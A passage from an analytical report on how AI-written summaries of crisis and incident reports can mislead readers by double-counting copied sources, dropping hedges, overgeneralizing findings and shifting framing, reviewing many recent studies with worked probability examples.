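Reports in a crisis often share an origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test of where each source's support for a claim ultimately comes from, which the paper calls its "evidence root". Reposts of one press release or wire story share a root, so they count as a single source. In the outbreak, four of the six messages have the same root, the clinic. Early reports from a disaster are also often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory, according to *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis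 reporting* (2026).

A calculation shows how much harm the miscounting can do. Suppose that food ($F$) and water ($W$) seem equally likely at first. If the items of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are independent under either explanation, the odds of food against water are

$$\frac{P(F \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(W \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid F)}{P(e_1 \mid W)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(e_n \mid F)}{P(e_n \mid W)}.$$

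Suppose the clinic's report is four times as likely if the food is to blame, and the nurse's report is 20 times as likely if the water is. Together they give odds of 4/20 for food, or five to one in favor of water. Someone who mistakes the clinic's report and its three repetitions for four independent reports will use $4^4 = 256$ instead of 4, and get odds of 256/20, or about 13 to one in favor of food. The repetitions then outweigh the nurse's report, the most diagnostic evidence the office has, even though they add no information.

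Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles for near-duplicates and linked 18.9 percent of them to a copy in another outlet. In 165 cases, the same text appeared in 11 to 50 outlets. They labeled 150 of the matched pairs with an AI assistant's help and found that about a fifth shared only boilerplate, such as login notices. But their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection, so they must have missed many real copies.

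They also tested whether models mistake copies of a report for confirmation of it. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little information besides the reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
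|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

For the two small models, three reprints were far more convincing than one report, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, rejected or declined to judge every reprinted claim when it had the note. But when the reports were worded differently and the note described them as rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36 percent of the claims.

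The experiment is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the models judged claims rather than writing summaries. All four models predate 2026. Still, the result about wording is worrying because language models are good at rewording. The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copies caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten. If ten partner agencies each send an AI-written digest of the same wire story, the office that receives them may mistake the digests for ten separate confirmations.

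Better labels on sources might not be enough. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found in experiments that models normally prefer institutional sources, but that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source can reverse that preference. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recognized where evidence came from, or how reliable it was, but failed to use that knowledge.

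Frequency also affects what newer models remember from training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions to which the web offers two documented answers. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both answers 52 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 45 and 44 percent of the time, and mostly gave one correct answer and left out the other. The more common account was more likely to appear. The models had no documents to consult, so this matters mainly when a model adds background from memory, such as the cause of an earlier outbreak.

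### Instructions that preserve a conflict

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examines how Wikipedia's language editions describe three disputed events in Romanian history. The editions rely on different sources. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the 1330 Battle of Posada had 119 citations between them, only two of which appeared in more than one edition. Someone who read only one edition would have little idea that historians disagree.

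One test of summaries used the Night Attack of 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler fought the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and matched those that conflict, such as claims about whether the attack succeeded. It then wrote summaries under four different instructions, and a separate model instance scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
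|---|---|---|
| Standard: summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator: write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic: write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial: attribute each claim and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the standard instruction, the model tried to resolve the conflict and often chose one side's version. The adversarial instruction got a perfect score, but it requires almost exactly what Creanga and colleagues define as a neutral summary, which describes the conflict and attributes the claims without endorsing either side. The academic instruction is more informative, because it doesn't mention disagreement and the summaries still preserved the conflict. The model could therefore report both versions, but a plain request to summarize often failed to make it do so.

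The test covers one battle, with one source on each side, so it can't show what happens to a lone dissenting report among ten. Creanga and colleagues also warn against false balance, where a summary gives a baseless account the same weight as a sound one. Rival national histories may never be reconciled, but an outbreak has a cause that officials need help finding. A summary that gave every theory equal space could leave them drifting from one to the next, as the largest group of doctors did in Rudolph's simulator.

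Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tested whether language models' summaries reflect the balance between opposing opinions. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between the two sides, and the rest were split 75 to 25. When simply asked for a summary, the models misrepresented the split in 55 to 58 percent of the review summaries and about two-thirds of the political ones.

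These figures don't show how often summaries left out the minority view. A model that always gave both sides equal space would fail on every lopsided set, or two-thirds of the total. That could even explain the political result.

One remedy is to have the model first count how many texts take each side, then write a summary that reflects the count. In tests, this made many summaries more proportional, especially with larger models when the prompt also included an instruction to be fair or to reason step by step. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, benefited less, and in one example it skipped the count. The summaries were most proportional when the prompt included the correct counts.

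Proportional representation is a good aim for summaries of public opinion but a poor one for summaries of a crisis. In the outbreak, four of the six messages concern the festival, so a proportional summary would give the festival two-thirds of the space and the six pupils a sixth. A version for crises would have to count the separate origins of the messages instead of the messages themselves, and give extra weight to whatever the leading explanation can't account for. Huang and colleagues did not test such a version.

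### What newer models do better

*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of summaries of conflicting news. It uses 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles, and questions that the articles answer differently. GPT-4's summaries included less than 40 percent of these differing answers, though that result is now mainly of historical interest.

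When Padmakumar and colleagues used the same stories two years later, GPT-3.5's summaries answered 33 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o's answered 55 percent. Selecting a varied set of key points before writing raised GPT-4o's score to 58 percent and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 48 to 59 percent. Claude's improvement suggests that part of the loss occurs when a model selects material and writes at the same time.

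Aghaebe and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Qwen-14B, a much smaller model, could write reasonable summaries of conflicting film reviews without a separate aggregation step, while results for some other models fell sharply. An organization can't assume that a model handles disagreement well because it is large or because a similar model does. Developers are working on aggregation steps and on omission detectors such as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026).

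Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of models from 2026 in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five kinds of material, including the 245 news stories. They gave the models favorable instructions for the news, which were to present both versions of any important conflict, with attribution, and not to silently adopt the most repeated version.

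Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. On a sample of 24 news stories, the human summaries scored 0.38 points higher than the average model for informativeness and 0.32 higher for faithfulness to the sources. The models scored 0.06 higher for coherence. Because the models might have seen the original human summaries in training, the researchers had people write new ones, and the human lead grew to 0.44 for informativeness and 0.38 for faithfulness. The human news summaries also scored higher on automated checks against the source articles, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for the models.

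These gaps are moderate. Liu and colleagues did not separately score whether a summary kept both sides of a conflict, which matters most here, so the missing information could be a rival account or merely some background. On scientific papers, the human lead in informativeness grew with length, from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 for the longest. A large incident produces far more text than a long scientific paper.

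### Whether human writers leave out more

People who summarize in a crisis also leave things out, as the relay officer at Stockwell and the manager on the *Columbia* mission did, and they may do so more often than a model would. Liu and colleagues' results count against this objection for news, but the people who wrote the new summaries had up to two hours for each one, while a duty officer may have ten minutes.

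*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) provides the only direct comparison from crises. It compares 121 situation reports by humanitarian organizations on five disasters, including Cyclone Idai in 2019, with 261 reports by two DeepSeek models, each written from up to 400 social media posts from a single day. Other models checked every report for 15 types of information, such as casualties, damage and access to the affected area.

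The AI reports looked about as complete as the human ones. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of AI reports scored 0.827 out of 1 and the human reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the four AI judges rated the human reports higher. But across three hurricanes and cyclones, the AI reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. They also gave the date, issuing organization and authority of the report less often in every comparison, which makes it harder to tell an update from a repetition.

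Most of the figures were missing because the humanitarian organizations had information that the models never received. At most a fifth of the official numbers appeared anywhere in that day's posts, and when Kumar checked 25 of those matches by hand, only four referred to the same thing. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an organization relies on social media for its situation reports, but it provides little evidence about whether a person or a model would summarize the same material better. Kumar's list of 15 types also doesn't include hedges or disputed causes, so a report could omit every rival explanation and still get full marks.

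None of these studies compared which explanations a person and a model kept when given the same conflicting crisis reports and the same short deadline. The comparison would be inexpensive to run with messages from past incidents whose causes investigators have since established.

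## How tentative claims become firm ones

A summary can mention every explanation and still bias readers toward one by stating it more firmly than the source did. This happens through small changes in wording. Researchers have measured how often language models make these changes, but they used research papers, radiology reports and hospital notes rather than crisis reports, so the evidence is indirect.

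### Four small edits

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "possibly" or "one source says". Dropping one is the simplest way to make a claim firmer, but there are others. For an invented example, suppose that a company's payment service fails one morning:

| Edit | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | The strange logins may come from an intruder. | The strange logins come from an intruder. |
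| Past finding put in the present | Restarting the server restored payments at two branches. | Restarting the server restores payments. |
| Lost attribution | A contractor told the help desk that the firewall was off overnight. | The firewall was off overnight. |
| Possibility restated as a cause | Engineers can't rule out that the 9 a.m. update caused the failure. | The failure stems from the 9 a.m. update. |

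Each new sentence is shorter than the original and covers the same topics, so someone checking it quickly would probably accept it. The change of tense turns a result from two branches on one morning into a claim about what happens everywhere, even though it looks like the most harmless change. The summary also omits the contractor, so a reader who doubts the claim about the firewall no longer knows whom to call.

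People in an incident channel often hedge informally, as in "hmm, looks like the update?", and summaries may lose these hedges most easily. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges. Formal hedges became slightly more common, but not enough to make up for the loss.

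### What the edits do to the odds

Suppose the company's managers consider two explanations, a cyberattack ($A$) and a faulty update ($U$), and think them equally likely at first. They receive three reports:

- Report 1, from the security desk, notes that strange logins may come from an intruder. With its hedge, this report is three times as likely if there is an attack.
- Report 2, from customer support, repeats what the security desk wrote. It adds nothing.
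- Report 3, from an engineer, notes that only the servers with the new update have failed. This is six times as likely if the update is to blame.

Multiplying the ratios, as in the outbreak example, gives the odds of an attack:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{reports})}{P(U \mid \text{reports})} = 1 \times 3 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of 1/3, or 33 percent. Now suppose the managers read only a summary, and its errors accumulate:

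| What the managers work from | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three reports, read correctly | 3 × 1 × 1/6 = 1/2 | 33% |
| Report 3 is missing | 3 × 1 = 3 | 75% |
| Report 2 also looks independent | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |
| Report 1 has also lost its hedge | 9 × 3 = 27 | 96% |

In the last row, report 1 counts as 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. This is a reasonable reading of the firmer wording, because security staff might write "may come from an intruder" on many ordinary days but will rarely write "come from an intruder" unless they have checked.

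The missing report distorts the odds most, by a factor of six, compared with a factor of three for each of the other two errors. But the lost hedge alone would change the leading explanation. If the managers had all three reports and recognized the repetition, but read report 1 as 9 to 1, the odds of an attack would be 9 to 6, or a 60 percent chance.

At 33 percent, the managers would probably undo the update first, since that is quick and easy to reverse. At 96 percent, they would more likely disconnect the service to keep the intruder out and leave the faulty update in place. The ratios are invented, so they show how large the effect could be but not how often it occurs.

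### Overgeneralized research findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were already in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

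They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category with no number or limit, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

In this study, an overgeneralization is a broad conclusion that appears in the summary but not in the original. For example, one abstract reported that a vein operation "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical option. In DeepSeek's summary, the operation "is a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

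The table shows how often the six newer models overgeneralized when they summarized 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | no test |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | no test |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

With the plain request, these models narrowed a broad conclusion, the opposite error, in only 2 to 5 percent of cases. The older models overgeneralized less often, with rates from 5 percent for Claude 2 to 21.5 percent for LLaMA 2, but those figures cover all 200 abstracts, not only the medical ones.

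Across the study, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. Of the models tested with and without this request, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording of the request.

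Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with medical experts, who had summarized the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. In summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, because a ratio of odds is larger than a ratio of rates when the event is common. For example, if 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same ratio would put the models at 76 percent, less than twice as many. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which overgeneralized least. The experts had little reason to exaggerate, and other human writers, such as those in a press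 office, might have overgeneralized more.

The study measured how broad a claim was, which is related to how certain it was but not the same. Many of the broad conclusions still contained words like "suggests" or "may". The researchers did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and many writers normally report results in the present tense. The rates therefore measure how often models changed the scope of a finding, and some of those changes would not have misled anyone.

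Models may turn tentative claims into firm ones because they are trained with human raters who reward answers that sound confident and widely useful. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible cause. It found that models rated sweeping statements about science higher than laypeople and experts did.

### Tests of 2026 models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty directly and included newer models. Most of its tasks involved rewriting single sentences instead of summarizing, so it does not replicate Peters and Chin-Yee's study. In one task, models rewrote research findings as if for *The New York Times*. In another, they paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini, a separate model, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. The table gives results for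 the largest model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | News: certainty raised | News: certainty lowered | Radiology: certainty raised | Radiology: certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models changed the certainty of the news sentences about half the time or more. But GPT-5.4 weakened those findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so a bias toward certainty is common but not universal. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones from the same company.

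Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller models on whole documents, with tasks that included summarizing. Between 15 and 25 percent of the claims from research abstracts changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For radiology reports, only 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed.

These figures are rough, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain. Still, the judging model came closer to their average view than a typical person did. People also change certainty when they rewrite. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five smaller models. The journalists may have had more than one sentence to work from, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

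The closest parallel to a crisis summary is the note a doctor writes for the next shift. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models write such notes from hospital documents. The researchers had marked 9,184 phrases in the documents that show how certain a diagnosis is, like "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism". Given a plain request, the models left out about half of the conditions. Of those they kept, they preserved the original level of certainty for 43 to 46 percent, turned 38 to 42 percent into definite statements, and added doubt to only about 2 percent.

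The true rate of lost hedges may differ, since more than a third of the phrases marked by the software were firm negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Two reviewers checked a sample of the marked phrases and found 82 percent correct. The tendency toward certainty is so strong that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it. Omissions also matter, because if a summary drops a "possible" diagnosis, the next doctor may not consider that rival explanation.

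### Asking a model to keep the doubt

Instructions that mention uncertainty work better than a general request for accuracy. When Du and colleagues told the models to stick to the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of certainty levels preserved in handoff summaries rose to 56–63 percent, and the share of definite statements fell to 24–29 percent. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty. Together, the three instructions cut the share of altered news sentences from 64 to 42 percent, but only the third stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it.

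The models seem able to recognize most of the hedges they drop. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one phrase at a time and asked it to rate the phrase's certainty on a five-level scale, the model chose the right level 78 percent of the time.

Advice about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, is less dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero and recommended it for high-stakes work. But Belem and colleagues found that at zero, models changed the certainty of claims more often, mostly by increasing it. An organization would have to test the effect of temperature on its own model and reports.

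AI systems can also overcorrect and understate how well the evidence supports a claim. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tested systems that rate how well a set of research papers supports a conclusion. Human checkers had rated the support for 61 conclusions as moderate and for 35 as weak. In the paper's own system, also called CalBrief, a language model extracted the evidence, and a fixed rule then rated the support as "moderate", "weak", "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". The system gave a "moderate" rating to only 2 of the 61 conclusions that the human checkers had rated as moderately supported, and it rated 21 of them as having "insufficient evidence".

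The fault lay mostly in the design, not in the models' judgment. The rule marked a conclusion down when it lacked broader evidence, such as tests in real use, even if the conclusion made no claim about real use. The same kind of rule, applied to an incident report, would mark "the servers with the update have failed" as uncertain because nobody had checked the company's other offices. Models that simply chose between "moderate" and "weak" agreed with the checkers 64 to 69 percent of the time, which is much better than the rule but hardly better than the 64 percent they would have scored by answering "moderate" every time.

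GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash also became much more cautious when they could answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". Some of this comes from the scoring, because the checkers had only two labels and any other answer counted as wrong. When Fu and colleagues merged the two extra labels into "weak", Claude Sonnet's ratings matched the checkers' better than when it had only two options. The other two models did not improve.

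Too much caution can mislead as badly as too little, because a hedge is useful only if stronger claims lack it. In the payment example, suppose a summary keeps all three reports but hedges the engineer's so heavily that the managers read it as 1.5 to 1 for the update instead of 6 to 1. The odds of an attack are then 3/1.5, or 2 to 1, and the managers again favor the wrong explanation. If the summary hedged the security desk's report just as heavily, the managers would be back at even odds, having learned nothing from either report.

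### Summaries of summaries

A large organization may summarize the same information several times on its way to the top. People already lose doubt at each step, through uncertainty absorption. If a language model writes the summaries, the loss can be roughly estimated by assuming that each summary keeps the same share $r$ of the hedges it receives, so that $r^n$ remain after $n$ summaries. At the highest rate Du and colleagues found for a plain request, about 46 percent, three summaries would leave roughly a tenth of the hedges. At their highest rate for the careful instruction, 63 percent, a quarter would remain.

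That estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every hedge is equally likely to be lost at every step. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For radiology sentences, the loss built up over the passes. The share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one pass to 40 percent after five. For research findings, nearly all the change came in the first pass.

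Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used much longer chains. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 100 times. They ran each chain 100 times. A 195-word news story about library repairs shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, but hedges typically disappeared after a single step. No organization has 100 levels, but a loss in the first step would affect a short chain too. However, the finding about hedges rests on only two phrases in one invented story.

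A second experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative versions became firmer, as expected, but the most certain ones became more moderate, and all ten ended up at nearly the same level of certainty. If a reporting chain works this way, its main effect is that rumors and confirmed facts reach the official at the top in the same calm, fairly confident tone. Readers also found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the originals were tentative or certain.

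The way a system stores information can also make tentative claims seem firm. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a chain in which one AI agent interviews the sender, another extracts the content and a third answers the recipient's questions. Each handover lost or distorted some information. The storage format did not properly separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the last agent presented them all with equal confidence.

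Researchers have studied repeated AI summarizing, but under conditions unlike those in most organizations. In the two main experiments, one model reworked its own output under a fixed instruction, with no people in between. In a real reporting chain, each level adds information of its own and writes for a different reader, and an experienced officer may restore a doubt that the model dropped or remove one that it kept.

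Hedges may also disappear before anyone summarizes a report, because report writers use language models too. Some indirect evidence comes from *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026), which examined 44,946 papers from four machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, hedging words in the abstracts fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. For abstracts of average length, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level, which Jang and colleagues consider more consistent with AI editing than with a general shift toward bolder claims. But they studied researchers' writing rather than AI summaries, and they did not know which researchers had used AI or check whether the missing hedges had marked real doubts.

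## How the framing of a summary moves its readers

The writer of a summary has to preserve explanations and hedges, and also choose what to put first and how to describe it. Experiments show that these choices influence readers of product reviews, history and news. None of the experiments involved crisis staff, so the evidence for organizations in a crisis is indirect.

### Tone, cause and problem

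For an invented example, suppose that a hospital's electronic drug-ordering system fails on 3 of its 14 wards at 6 a.m. The supplier had installed an update at 5:30. The day before, several employees had clicked on a link in a fake email. Two patients have received their medicine late, and nobody knows yet whether an intruder has copied any patient records. A summary can set the tone, suggest a cause and decide which outcome counts as the problem, all without a false statement:

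| What the frame sets | One accurate version | Another accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Eleven of 14 wards are ordering drugs as usual. | Three of 14 wards can't order drugs electronically. |
| Cause | The system failed half an hour after the supplier's update. | The system failed the day after employees clicked on a link in a fake email. |
| Problem | Two patients have received their medicine late. | Nobody knows whether an intruder has copied patient records. |

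The tone of a summary affects how seriously the team takes the failure. A duty manager who reads that most wards are working as usual may handle it alone, but one who reads that three wards can't order drugs may wake the director. The suggested cause affects whether the team calls the supplier or the security team first. The problem that the summary emphasizes affects what the team tries to achieve. Late medicine is a reason to restore the system quickly, while a possible theft of records is a reason to keep it disconnected and preserve the evidence, which leaves the wards on paper for longer. The emphasized problem can also suggest a cause, since a team worried about stolen records will naturally think of an attacker.

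The two sentences about tone contain the same information, but in the other rows, each version leaves out a fact that the other includes. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in research on political communication. Equivalency frames present the same facts in more positive or more negative terms, while emphasis frames change which considerations seem to matter. An editor can often correct a misleading emphasis by adding a missing fact or moving a fact up, but a misleading tone is harder to correct because no fact is missing.

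### How often models change the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarize it. Models from five families (GPT, Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma) summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then labeled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42 percent of cases.

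The researchers also checked whether summaries favored early material. They split each text into thirds and scored how close the summary was in meaning to each third, with 1 meaning identical. They counted a summary as favoring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third, which happened in 10.12 percent of cases.

Both averages cover models with very different results. The table combines figures from the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), with results for Qwen and Gemma that Alessa and colleagues later reported to its peer reviewers.

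| Model | Tone changed, interviews | Tone changed, reviews | Favored the beginning, interviews | Favored the beginning, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 16% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 22% | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 22% | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| Phi-3 mini | 26% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 46% | 28% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 42% | 27% | 18% | 24% |

The two newest of the six models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the tone of interviews most often, so newer models do not necessarily do better. But all six are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026.

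Some of the changes may be labeling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the buyers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15 percent of the pairs would appear to change even if no tone had changed ($1 - 0.92^2 \approx 0.15$), which is as high as the lowest rates in the table. The mistakes are probably related, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too, so the share of false changes should be lower than 15 percent.

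A change of tone can also make a summary more useful. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer praises a tablet's apps and speed but is returning it because it has too little storage. GPT-4o mini labeled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the return, which most shoppers would want to know about. Similarly, a good summary of a long, routine log with one alarming entry should sound more alarming than the log.

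### What the purchase experiment measured

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the reviews. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more for the same product.

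The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 percent (84 divided by 52 is about 1.62). The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this result as people being "32% more likely" to buy.

The effect is large partly because the researchers picked extreme cases, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a badly distorted summary can do, not what an ordinary one does. In the first version's data, which cover four of the models, only about 4 percent of review summaries became more positive in this way. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. The most common change in those data was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage purchases.

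The experiment also had no human-written summaries for comparison. A summary that turns a negative review into a positive one has probably left out complaints, and a person's summary with the same omissions might lead readers to buy just as many headsets. When a peer reviewer raised this point, Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study could not show whether models are more biased than people, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers are not feasible. That reply applies less to a crisis team, which could assign a member of staff to write the summaries.

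The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions, and none worked across all models and tasks. In one test, they told Llama 3 (8B) to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment. The share of interviews whose tone changed fell only from 21.9 to 21.0 percent. For reviews, that share rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent, and the share of summaries that favored the beginning rose from 7 to 23 percent.

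### Accurate accounts that changed opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested factually accurate summaries. Their 1,912 participants, who resembled the US population, each read about two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read a default account by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher, or an account it wrote after they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt.

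Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

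The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary from person to person. A value of 0.14 is small. A person who read the default account would hold a more liberal opinion than a person who read Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the accounts had no effect.

These results are better evidence about ordinary summaries than the purchase experiment is, because the researchers compared the default accounts with text written by people and did not select those accounts for being slanted. But Wikipedia may have its own slant, so the study can't show which account was closer to neutral. It also measured political opinions rather than beliefs about what had happened or why.

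Prior opinions protected some readers more than others. The liberal accounts shifted conservative readers' opinions about as much as liberal readers', while the conservative accounts had a clear effect only on conservatives. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, the researchers chose little-known events because a short text is less likely to change a firm opinion. People in the first hours of a crisis are in a similar position because few have a firm view of its cause.

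In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, one of the researchers calls the effects "modest" but suggests they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Crisis staff may read a new summary every shift, and those summaries may share a slant if the same model writes them all. The experiment tested people in only one sitting, so it can't show whether the effects build up with repeated exposure.

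### Tone that readers notice

Khatiwada and colleagues tried to separate the effects of tone and one-sidedness. They used language models to rewrite real political news, such as a story about emergency managers who were not counting on help from the federal disaster agency. The rewrites were either neutral or extreme in sentiment, and either balanced or one-sided. About 180 people in the United States each read one of the four versions, and another 45 read the original article.

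Extreme sentiment made readers feel worse and trust the article less. They were especially likely to see bias when an article covered both sides in extreme language. The researchers link this to the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against their side. A crisis summary that described both a possible attack and a possible accident in dramatic terms might also seem unfair to readers.

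The paper is inconsistent about which factor mattered more. Its abstract emphasizes sentiment, but its introduction reports that sentiment changed little and that one-sidedness had more influence on how biased the article seemed to readers. The experiment was too small to settle the question, since a comparison between two groups of 45 people can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.6 or larger, four times the effect of GPT-4o's default accounts of history. The models also removed quotations from some articles without being asked to, so the versions differed in more than sentiment and balance.

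If readers do distrust extreme language, calm summaries may be more likely to mislead them. A manager who reads that hackers are "ravaging" the hospital will probably ask for evidence. The statement that the system failed half an hour after an update sounds like a plain fact, but it also suggests a cause. Labeling a summary as AI-generated may not make readers more careful. In this experiment, people trusted the article slightly more when told that a language model had modified it.

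### What investors gain from summaries

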